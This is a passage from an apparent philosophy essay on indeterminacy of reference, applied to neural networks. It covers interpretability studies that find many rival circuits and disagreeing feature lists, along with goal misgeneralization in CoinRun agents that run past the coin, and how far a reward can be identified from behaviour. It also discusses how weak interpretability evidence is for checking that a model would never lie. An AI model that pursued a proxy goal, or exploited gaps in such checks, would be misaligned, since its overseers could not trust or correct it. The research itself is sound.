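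Sydney is a much stranger candidate referent for "London" than proper mass is for "mass", but it does no harm because the interpretation also changes the predicates to compensate. Nothing else in Newton's language changes to compensate for a change in "mass". The harm therefore depends on which whole sentences differ in truth value between interpretations, not on how many interpretations there are or how strange they are.

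The word "determinately" complicates this slightly. An interpreter can swap any bald man with a man who has a full head of hair, so that "bald" no longer applies to the bald man. So there is nobody to whom "bald" applies on every admissible interpretation, and "There is someone who is determinately bald" is false, although "Determinately, someone is bald" is still true. Williams counts this as a concern because philosophers use sentences like the first to explain why vague words mislead us. But the problem arises only for those who treat vagueness and permuted reference as the same phenomenon. Anyone else can use a separate "determinately" for vagueness, defined without the permuted interpretations.

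### Why truth conditions might be enough

Donald Davidson accepted that there is no fact about what any word refers to. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, says that reference leads a "strange double life" in Davidson's work, because it is also central to his account of how people can learn a language. The two claims are compatible if reference is only what Davidson called "a theoretical construct", a device for working out the truth conditions of sentences. People need such a device because they know a limited number of words but can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Any permuted scheme of reference can serve this purpose, because they all give the same truth conditions.

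Davidson compared the choice between schemes to the choice between temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct than the other.

The reason for caring mainly about whole sentences is that people use them to make claims, and an observer can compare those claims with how things are. Someone who utters only a name hasn't claimed anything, so the observer has nothing to compare.

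This reasoning seems to apply at least as well to a network. To predict when the sprinklers will run, an engineer needs to know that a whole state occurs when Flopsy is in the garden and that this state turns on the water. To explain why the lettuces survived, the engineer can add that the state was usually true when it occurred. Reinterpreting one part of the state as standing for the shed changes neither the prediction nor the explanation, if the interpreter adjusts the other parts too.

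In one sense, even the whole state is still about Flopsy. Williams suggests that a whole thought is about an object if the thought can be true only in situations where that object exists. "London is pretty" could have been true if nobody had founded Sydney, but not if nobody had founded London, so the thought is about London, whichever city the word "London" refers to. The definition needs work, because it implies that contradictions are about everything and that "Beethoven is famous" isn't about Beethoven, since the sentence is true now and he no longer exists. But it gives sensible results for ordinary thoughts about things that might not have existed.

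Some philosophers doubt that the permuted interpretations are admissible. Jackman, in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, objects that Davidson's theories of truth are parts of larger theories of behaviour, so it is far from obvious that a permuted theory fits all the evidence equally well. Williams, in *Permutations and Foster Problems*, finds it unclear whether the permutation argument works in the kind of semantics Davidson preferred. If they are right, reference is more determinate than Davidson thought. The case for harmlessness doesn't depend on whether they are right, since its conclusion is only that we would lose nothing important if the permuted interpretations were admissible.

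### Four costs that Williams sets aside

*The price of inscrutability* considers whether anyone can accept such extreme indeterminacy. The most obvious complaint is that it is unbelievable. When someone points at a red ball and says "That red ball is shiny", we have to accept that "that red ball" might just as well refer to the Taj Mahal. Williams replies that philosophers have seriously defended other unbelievable views, and that their opponents rightly look for better objections than disbelief. A defender can also allow an everyday sense of "refers" in which "'London' refers to London" is trivially true.

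The argument can start from any interpretation that fits the facts about whole sentences, because it requires only that the permuted variants of such an interpretation fit them too. This answers another worry, that the argument undermines itself because it seems to build deviant interpretations out of the intended one and then concludes that no interpretation is the intended one.

The philosopher Vann McGee raised a more technical problem. If "London" refers to Sydney in every possible situation, then it refers to something that doesn't exist in situations where London exists without Sydney. The interpreter could avoid this by using a different reshuffling in each situation, but then the name would refer to different things in different situations, and most philosophers deny that ordinary names do this. Williams answers that we can refer to Beethoven now although he no longer exists. He adds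 that the evidence that names keep their referents across situations comes from the truth conditions of whole sentences, which the permuted interpretations preserve.

Williams takes more seriously the idea that understanding a word requires a belief about what it refers to. Someone who accepted Davidson's view would then have such beliefs while also thinking that there is no fact about whether they are correct. But it is controversial whether understanding requires beliefs about single words. Williams also argues that the contents of these beliefs might vary with the reference of the words, which would make the beliefs true.

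McGee's problem and the replies to it also apply to the garden network. The disbelief and the problem about understanding don't seem to apply, since the network has no opinions about what its own states refer to.

### Words that keep their reference

The objection that Williams upholds concerns reasoning. Nothing so far prevents an interpreter from switching from one reshuffling to another partway through the day. Suppose "London" refers to London until noon and to Sydney afterwards, and every predicate changes at noon to compensate. Each sentence still has its usual truth conditions at any time, so this interpretation fits the facts about whole sentences as well as the others do. If those are the only facts that count, it is never determinate that a name keeps the same referent from one moment to the next.

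This doesn't follow just from there being no fact about what "London" refers to at each moment. The choices could have been linked across time, as the choices for the two square roots of −1 are linked. So Williams has to construct the switching interpretation. He joins two permuted interpretations at noon, a method he calls "cut and shunt".

The argument "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female" is good because of its form, but its form guarantees a true conclusion from true premises only if the words keep their meanings. "It is now exactly 12 o'clock" follows from itself, yet someone who says it truly and repeats it a moment later says something false. Williams concludes that an actual piece of reasoning is in good logical standing only if it has a valid form and none of its words change reference along the way. If it is never determinate that words keep their reference,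 no reasoning is determinately in good standing. Some reasoning clearly is, so he rejects the extreme indeterminacy.

Milder indeterminacy mostly avoids this problem. Naturalness might rule out Sydney as a referent of "London" without settling whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. It could still favour an interpretation on which "rabbit" refers to the same kind of thing all day over one on which it switches from animals to parts at noon.

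Even on the extreme view, the switch at noon would never lead anyone from truth to falsehood. The premises keep their truth conditions after noon, so if they were true in the morning they are true in the afternoon, and the valid form then guarantees that the conclusion is true. One could therefore say that good reasoning requires only that whole sentences keep their truth conditions.

Williams considers this in a note and says that it is too weak. In his example, someone infers "The current president is a Republican" from the same sentence, but one Republican replaces another as president between the premise and the conclusion. Williams intends "the current president" to refer to the particular person in office at the time. The reasoning is bad because a Democrat could have won. But if the premise and conclusion are about different people, they seem to have different truth conditions, so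 the example doesn't seem to be one where only the reference changes.

A better example might be someone who says "She is the same height as her" while pointing to Ann and then to Beth, and later repeats the sentence while pointing to Beth and then to Ann. The truth conditions are the same although both referents have changed, but a speaker who hadn't noticed the change was lucky that they were. In the noon case, the truth conditions don't stay the same by luck, because the predicates are certain to compensate for the change in reference. Davidson could therefore require a guarantee that truth conditions will stay fixed. He would have to give up the usual explanation of why valid arguments work, which is that each word keeps its reference. That is a real loss, but it seems smaller than Williams thinks.

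### A network that reuses its states

Williams notes that the argument also covers reasoning in an inner language, if thinkers have one. So suppose that the garden network has a memory and reasons in three steps:

1. It forms the state that Flopsy is in the garden.
2. It forms the state that everything in the garden will get wet.
3. It takes the "Flopsy" part from memory and joins it to a "will get wet" part.

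An interpreter might start swapping Flopsy with the shed between steps 2 and 3. If the stored part still stands for Flopsy but the "will get wet" part follows the new scheme, the combined state is true exactly when the shed will get wet. That is the wrong truth condition, so the facts about whole states exclude this interpretation. Whenever a network builds a new state out of old parts, the interpreter must use the same scheme for all of them.

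The interpreter can avoid the problem by saying that the "Flopsy" part changed its referent while in memory, so that it stands for the shed by step 3. Every whole state then keeps its truth conditions. But nothing inside the network changed when the referent supposedly did, so anyone who thinks that causes, functions or naturalness help to fix content has a reason to reject this interpretation.

Someone who cares only about whole states has to accept interpretations that switch schemes between steps. With two schemes available at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible interpretations. As long as the interpreter reads every part of a state by the scheme in force when the network uses that state, these interpretations agree about every state at every step, so longer reasoning increases their number without creating any gaps.

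Williams is mainly concerned with knowledge, because people extend what they know partly by deduction. If an unconscious network knows nothing, it has no deductive knowledge to lose, and an engineer can still rely on its true states to lead to other true states. If it does know things by deduction, and Williams is right about what deduction requires, then its parts must determinately keep their reference, and something besides the truth conditions of whole states must fix that reference.

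### When interpretations disagree about whole sentences

Quine also claimed, more radically, that some sentences are true on some acceptable interpretations and false on others, as Eklund describes it in *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy*. Permuted interpretations don't illustrate this claim. Quine kept classical logic, so each acceptable interpretation still makes every sentence either true or false.

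Eklund distinguishes two levels of indeterminacy, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Cuts and Clouds*. Indeterminacy is first-level if a sentence has a third status between truth and falsity, and second-level if no assignment of meanings is determinately the best. Eklund thinks that vagueness is second-level. Supervaluationists connect the two levels, because they hold that a sentence is neither true nor false when admissible interpretations disagree about it.

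Permuted interpretations are second-level too, as none of them is determinately the best. But they all give each whole sentence the same truth value, so supervaluation produces no truth-value gaps. Davidson's defence works only for this kind of indeterminacy. It doesn't help with a network whose state could be about rabbits or about their usual signs, because those interpretations differ over whether the state correctly represents the cardboard rabbit. Nor does it help if we can't distinguish wanting rabbits in the garden from wanting them out.

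Eklund's 2013 paper suggests that we should not treat all such disagreements alike. If someone introduces the word "nice" with rules for numbers below 13 and numbers above 15 but none for 14, one reasonable response to "14 is nice" is to reject it. A sentence about "mass" that is true on one of Field's candidates seems to deserve a more ambivalent response, since that candidate fits much of what Newton said. The question about the cardboard rabbit is more like the one about "mass" if rabbits and signs each fit most of what the network does. If nothing in the network's training or use bears on a situation, the case is more like the number 14.

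A network could have both kinds of indeterminacy at once. Suppose it has names for ten objects, its rabbit state could be about rabbits or signs, and every permuted version of both interpretations is admissible. The admissible set then has at least 7,257,600 members, but it produces exactly the same gaps as the two original interpretations. An interpreter can therefore group the interpretations that give every whole state the same truth conditions and keep one from each group, so any remaining disagreement is about when the network's states are true.

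## What studies of trained networks show about rival readings

Nobody can count a network's admissible interpretations without a settled theory of which facts fix content, but researchers have counted something similar. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network runs and which parts of the network carry out each step. In very small networks, they can look for every explanation that passes the field's tests, and they have found thousands.

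### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and output. They searched it using two common methods.

The first method starts with a circuit, a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. The researchers ran each possible circuit in isolation and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A reading passed if the gates, applied in sequence, always gave the values that the reading assigned to the neurons' activity.

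The second method starts with an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm checks that at least one input is 1, checks that not both are, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. To test whether a neuron carries out the first check, researchers record its activity when the inputs are 1 and 0, then set the neuron to that level while the inputs are 0 and 0. The same swap in the algorithm would change its output from 0 to 1, so the network's output should change too. Méloux and colleagues accepted an explanation only if the network and the algorithm gave the same output after every such swap.

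The first method found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 in all. The second tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network.

The researchers repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons per layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because a network doing more tasks has fewer unused parts. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits.

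### Rival algorithms with the same contents

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they differ about the algorithm or about where in the network it runs. Such explanations can still agree about what each neuron represents. For one XOR network, the researchers list everything that the second method found. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted the network, in 12 placements altogether. Two of the four were:

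- At least one input is 1, and it is not true that both are.
- It is not true that either both inputs are 1 or neither is.

A certain neuron carries the step "not both inputs are 1" on the first formula and "both inputs are 1" on the second. One step is the negation of the other. Whenever the first reading takes the neuron's activity to mean that "not both" is false, the second takes it to mean that "both" is true.

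In all 12 placements, this neuron separates the case where both inputs are 1 from the other cases. The other two neurons in its layer, wherever they appear, separate the case where neither input is 1 from the rest. The neurons in the next layer separate the two possible answers. The 12 explanations differ in which neurons the algorithm uses and how it combines them, but not in what any neuron's activity indicates, so treating them as interpretations would produce no truth-value gaps.

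The first method found 114,230 readings of the same network, and some of them assign conflicting content. In one circuit, the researchers could read a neuron in two ways, depending on where they drew the line between low and high activity.

| Neuron's activity | Inputs that cause it | Content if the line is at −0.003 | Content if the line is at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.321 | both are 0 | at most one input is 1 | neither input is 1 |
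| Between the lines | exactly one is 1 | at most one input is 1 | at least one input is 1 |
| Below −0.003 | both are 1 | both inputs are 1 | at least one input is 1 |

Every content in the table is true of the inputs that normally cause the activity. But if a fault produced the middle level of activity when both inputs were 0, the neuron's content would be true on the first reading and false on the second.

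In this case, the swapping test seems to decide between the readings. In every placement that passed, this neuron separates "neither input is 1" from "at least one is", which fits only the second reading. The comparison isn't exact, since the circuit was running alone and the swapping test used the whole network. Still, a researcher who had stopped after the first method might have called the content indeterminate when there was more evidence to collect. The search also allowed each neuron only two values, so it did not test whether the three levels of activity stand for how many inputs are 1.

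Even if a network could be read as running only one algorithm, its states might still have more than one possible content. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe how a middle step can get its content from its role, but they assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents. If two inputs stand for faces, a step that compares them can stand for whether the faces have the same expression. If the inputs might stand either for faces or for pictures of faces, the same choice arises for the step. Likewise, if the XOR network's inputs came from cameras at two ends of a garden, all 12 placements would leave open whether a 1 stood for a rabbit or for the usual signs of a rabbit.

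### Rival circuits in language models

Language models are too large for exhaustive search, but researchers can compare some of the circuits they find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They seemed to handle rare and common words in the same way, even though the circuits extracted using rare words had different connections from those extracted using common words. Circuits from one group of words generally worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two separate rules.

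These circuits seem to be rival descriptions of one computation, so they give no reason to assign the models several contents. This won't be true of all rival circuits, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own were not interchangeable.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Yavuz copied in the activity of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases, this moved the model's preference from the final answer, Scar, to the intermediate one, Simba. Among the questions where all 12 neurons together had this effect, two groups with no neuron in common could each produce it alone for 3 out of 10 in one model, 7 out of 10 in another and 7 out of 8 in a third. But if both groups push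 the model towards Simba, they are closer to duplicates of the same content than to rival readings.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how easily researchers could assign a content without evidence for one. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Almost nothing changed when Yavuz instead gave the neurons the activity they had on questions about other capitals. Their activity hardly varied from question to question. The model's preference depended on this activity, but there was no sign that the activity was about Paris or any other particular city.

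### Different lists of features

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features instead of circuits. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart and counted the two as shared if their similarity score was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

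For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the two lists had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. For a much smaller Pythia model, the lists had about 32,000 features each and shared 42%. Across nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in only one list. Many of the unshared features were hard to explain, but some were clear, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

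The amount of disagreement depended partly on the method. Older autoencoder designs produced more agreement, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features recurred. Longer training increased the overlap, and longer lists of features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity but not a complete inventory of what the network uses.

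Two such lists can differ without contradicting each other. If one has a feature for country names in legal citations and the other doesn't, both may be accurate about the features they include. The lists are rivals about content only if they assign incompatible contents to the same activity, which Paulo and Belrose didn't test. Their result is a bigger problem for arguments from absence. Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and so check that it would never lie. If a third of the features turn up in only one list out of nine, the lack of a feature for lying in one list is weak evidence that the model has none.

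Two large laboratories have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that investigators of bad behaviour often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. They don't need a unique list of the model's parts, but their answer should not depend on which of several equally good lists they use.

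### When researchers allow any mapping

Networks often spread a step of an algorithm over many neurons. For example, if two neurons have activities p and q, the sum p + q might encode the step even though neither neuron encodes it alone. Researchers therefore use a mapping, a reversible rule that redescribes a layer's activity in terms of new variables, and apply the swapping test to those variables. Most studies allow only linear mappings, in which the new variables are weighted sums such as p + q.

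Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is trivial. If a network performs a task, every algorithm for that task passes. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce any given output.
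- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the proof works because a layer's activity identifies the input, so a complicated enough mapping can compute the value that any step of any algorithm would have. For any given output, some activity would produce it, so the mapping can also turn each swap into activity that gives the required answer. Because the mapping itself computes the algorithm, we learn very little about the network from the mapping's success.

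The experiments show that how well an algorithm fits a network can depend heavily on which mappings are allowed. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to classify whether both or neither of the pairs matched, as opposed to only one. One algorithm for this task compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. With linear mappings, this algorithm fitted the network much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest where the comparisons take place. With non-linear mappings, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, and it also passed more than 80% of the swaps in networks with random weights.

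Another task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". An algorithm for this task perfectly fitted language models with random weights when the mappings were non-linear, even though such models can't do the task. With linear mappings, it came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

If a state had whatever content some mapping could assign to it, a random network would represent who gave the mango to whom, and its contents would be about as indeterminate as anyone has claimed. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a similar objection to loose theories of when a physical system carries out a computation. Few people would accept the conclusion about the random network, so some mappings must be inadmissible, but we still need to know which ones and why.

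### Which mappings to rule out

One test is whether a mapping works on new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another. They had found other non-linear mappings that did work on new data, so this test rules out only some non-linear mappings.

Geiger and colleagues also emphasise new cases. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that can be mapped onto it, but deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. Suppose a circuit for the task with two pairs has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the final answer. Together these imply whether the second pair matches, so that comparison can be mapped onto the circuit even though the circuit never makes it separately. If a child solved the task this way, we might not want to explain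 the child's success by saying that the child represents whether the second pair matches. But if the child does compare each pair, we can predict success when arrows replace the faces.

Good predictions make an explanation useful, but a philosopher may ask why they should settle content. Geiger and colleagues say that whether an explanation is good depends partly on its users' interests. If the admissible mappings depended on our interests in the same way, so would a network's contents. A teleological theory offers a better reason for predictions to settle content, at least for some networks. If training preserved a state because it helped with many different inputs, its role in handling those inputs is part of its function, regardless of what anyone wants to predict.

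Another option is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues partly support this, because later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly. But they also cite small networks that store sequences in a plainly non-linear way, which a strict limit would miss. The limit may also be too loose. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear mappings can link unrelated features so that together they imitate a step the researchers were looking for. In one test, a more flexible linear mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

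A stricter principle would allow only the network's own neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that neurons are far easier to understand than researchers had thought. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design. If that holds for networks in general, researchers would have a reason to prefer neurons regardless of which algorithm they hope to find. But in experiments by Sutter and colleagues, using the neurons as they are generally gave the worst fit. The principle also wouldn't guarantee a single reading, because Méloux and colleagues found their tens of thousands of circuit readings by reading neurons one at a time.

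Simplicity, which Lewis's appeal to naturalness was meant to capture, didn't pick out one explanation in their experiments either. They doubt that we should dismiss a quite different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

None of these principles mentions experience, so any of them could narrow the contents of an unconscious network if it is correct. Someone who thinks only experience can favour one interpretation will reply that the principles are rules for choosing convenient descriptions. The experiments can't settle that dispute, because researchers have to choose which mappings to allow before they can count the explanations that pass.

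## When indeterminacy defeats a claim about a system's goal

We can work out what the admissible interpretations of a network must agree on for a claim about its goal to be supertrue, even without a settled rule for which interpretations are admissible. The agreement required depends on what the claim is used for.

### Four uses of a goal attribution

Someone who says that the garden network aims to keep rabbits out of the garden might be doing any of these:

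| Use | Example | What all the admissible goals must share |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object wanted | Its goal is about rabbits, not lettuces | The thing that the goal is about |
| Saying which outcomes would satisfy the system | A night without rabbits would satisfy it | The verdict on every outcome that the claim covers |
| Predicting choices in a stated range | It will run the sprinklers when a rabbit is in plain view | The best choice in every situation in the range, given the beliefs that go with each goal |
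| Classing the goal as harmful or harmless | Its goal is no danger to the neighbours | The same side of whatever line the observer draws |

Candidate goals can agree for one purpose and disagree for another. Suppose the network's goal might be to keep rabbits out of a garden or to keep the lettuces there whole, and only rabbits eat the lettuces. These goals are about different things, and if a rabbit gets in one night but eats nothing, only the second is met. But either goal would lead the network to run the sprinklers when a rabbit approaches the lettuces, and neither endangers the neighbours. If both are admissible, "Its goal is about lettuces" is neither supertrue nor superfalse, while the prediction about the sprinklers and the claim that the goal is harmless to the neighbours are supertrue.

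In one way, the last use requires the least agreement among candidate goals, because goals with nothing else in common can all be harmless. But a single harmful candidate among harmless ones is enough to make "Its goal is harmless" neither true nor false. The goal is then not determinately harmless, which may be all that a cautious engineer needs to know.

Permuted reference defeats only the first use. The "Flopsy" part of a goal may stand for the garden shed on a permuted interpretation, so there is no fact about whether the goal names Flopsy or the shed. But the same outcomes fulfil the goal either way, so the choice of interpretation makes no difference to what would satisfy the network, what it will do or whether that does harm.

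If a network's rabbit state could stand for either rabbits or their usual signs, the claim "It aims to keep rabbits out of the garden", read literally, is neither supertrue nor superfalse, because on one admissible interpretation the network aims to keep out the signs. An observer who only wants to know what the network will do about a rabbit on the lawn can make a narrower claim about that behavior, which is supertrue.

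### A coin at the end of the level

Suppose engineers train an agent to play a video game by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, for the results. It gets a reward only for touching a coin, and in training the coin always lies against the right-hand end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" therefore fit the agent's training equally well.

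The table shows what we could say about the agent if both goals were admissible. We assume that the halfway coin is on a ledge the agent can run beneath, and that the agent sees the whole level and stops when it has achieved its goal.

| Claim | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin halfway | Coin behind the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal is to reach the coin | in the gap | in the gap | in the gap |
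| Touching the coin would satisfy it | supertrue | in the gap | in the gap |
| Setting off to the right serves its goal | supertrue | supertrue | in the gap |
| Staying where it is serves its goal | superfalse | superfalse | superfalse |
| The quickest way to its goal leaves the coin behind | superfalse | in the gap | in the gap |

The first row is the same throughout because moving the coin doesn't change the goal. The last row matters to an owner who needs the coin and would count losing it as a harm.

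In the third row, the coin is halfway along the level, which never happened in training. Either goal would still lead the agent to set off to the right. Two goals can therefore predict the same behaviour in situations the agent wasn't trained on, so the range of safe predictions need not match the range of training.

### What the agents did

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment with the game CoinRun. When they put the coin in random places, their agents still dodged obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

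Counting coins alone would have been a poor test of the agent's goal. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the first figure is weak evidence of even a partial goal of getting the coin. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It did not seek out the coin, and kept moving to the right past it.

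Since there was always a wall at the right-hand end, "reach the wall" was another candidate goal. Langosco and colleagues tested it with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. But the network also had a part called the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training without choosing the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chooses the moves therefore fitted "go right", while the critic fitted "be at the wall". If a goal is whatever a system's behaviour is directed at, the part that chooses the moves should count for more.

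In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Find the yellow thing" fits this behaviour much better than "find the line", but not perfectly. So some indeterminacy could remain even after researchers know everything an agent is disposed to do.

### Testing an agent and retraining it

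An agent's weights determine how it would act in levels nobody has tried. If those dispositions help to fix content, "reach the coin" was already inadmissible before anyone moved the coin. The entries marked "in the gap" would then describe what the engineers didn't know, and the test would remove their ignorance without making the agent's goal any more determinate.

Some teleological theories might hold that only the agent's history determines its goal. Both goals fit that history equally well, so both would still be admissible after the test. An agent that ran past the coin would be making a mistake on one interpretation and succeeding on the other.

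Changing the training is different, because it produces an agent with different dispositions and a different history. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more often if just 2% of the training levels placed it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

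Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare levels matter. Take an intended goal and a proxy, such as the coin and the right-hand end. A level is distinguishing if some way of acting that is best for the proxy is not best for the intended goal. Training rarely finds the best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). If it accepts any policy within ε of the best average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of distinguishing levels is no more than ε, then some acceptable policy pursues the proxy on every level.

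The proposed remedy is to keep choosing levels on which the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. A policy within ε of the best achievable result on this measure must also be within ε of the best score for the intended goal on any mix of levels. This guarantee assumes trainers can create the distinguishing levels and reward the right thing in them. In practice, current methods of this kind reduced the problem but did not always remove it.

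### Infinitely many rewards with the same best behaviour

Suppose we describe an agent's goal by a reward function, which gives a number to each step from one situation to the next. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to change such a function without changing which behaviour is best. Let s be the present situation, a the action and s′ the next situation. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. Take any function Φ that gives each situation a number, with 0 for situations that end the game. The new reward is

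R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole route, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each term after −Φ(s₀) cancels with a later one if Φ doesn't grow without limit. The total for every route from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best route doesn't change.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the coin be worth 10. One agent goes from the start to the middle and then to the coin. Another waits one step at the start and then takes the same route. Let Φ be 2 at the start, 5 at the middle and 0 at the coin, where the game ends.

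| Route | Total with the original reward | Total with the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, middle, coin | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 |
| Start, wait, middle, coin | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | −0.2 + 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.1 |

Both totals fall by 2, so the agent still does better not to wait. But the new reward gives the agent 2.5 for arriving in the middle, where the original gives nothing. If both rewards are admissible, "It values reaching the middle for its own sake" is neither true nor false. There are infinitely many candidates, one for each choice of Φ, but they all rank complete routes from the same start in the same order. The Φ terms cancel regardless of how actions lead to results, so the candidates would still agree if engineers changed the rules of the game.

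Ng and colleagues also showed that other changes, apart from multiplying every reward by the same positive number, can alter the best behaviour unless we assume more about the task. Recent work has extended this to agents that choose better actions more often but not always. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the discount rate and the workings of the environment are fixed, such an agent's behaviour determines its reward up to a change of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for more general situations and actions, and adds that rewards for things that never happen can also vary freely.

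### Two rewards that disagree about what the agent wants

Candidates do not always agree this closely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, but not how rational the person is. In their model, a planner p maps a reward R (what the person wants) to a policy π (what the person does), so p(R) = π.

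Now define an opposite planner, −p, which treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

An agent that collects every coin might like coins and plan well, or it might hate coins and plan so perversely that it always collects them. Both readings predict the same behaviour on every possible level, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

| | The rewards that differ by Φ | A reward and its negative |
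|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | infinitely many | two |
| Which actions the agent will take | they agree | they agree |
| Which outcomes would satisfy it better | they agree | they disagree |
| Whether its goal is harmful | they agree, if we judge by outcomes | they may disagree |

Whether a claim about a system's goal fails depends on whether the candidates disagree about something the claim covers, not on how many there are. Two candidates can therefore undermine such a claim more than infinitely many can.

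How much this disagreement matters depends on why someone wants to know the goal. A shopkeeper who employs the agent to collect coins can ignore it, since the agent will collect them on either reading. The disagreement would matter to engineers who used the attributed goal to build a better planner, because that planner might run away from coins. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar case, in which an AI system infers what a person wants and then tries to provide it. If every reward is possible, whatever the system does will fall short under some reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

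Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little extra description, so the perverse reading is about as simple as the sensible one. Some useless readings are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy, or that they want only to do whatever they do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to add assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't get these assumptions from observation.

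Most philosophers would make such an assumption. If a desire is partly a disposition to bring something about, an agent that reliably collects coins doesn't hate them. Requiring an interpretation to make the agent reasonable also rules out the reading on which it hates them. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about people, so it doesn't by itself make an unconscious network a special case. A defender of phenomenal intentionality might reply that people also have feelings. Someone who always got the opposite of what they wanted would presumably be miserable, and that misery would bear on which outcomes they wanted. An unconscious network has no feelings, so its interpreter has to rely more on the assumption that it is rational.

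### Agreement within the range of the claim

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general rule a mathematical form. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be the answer that someone wants from it, such as the best policy. The data leave no relevant ambiguity if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

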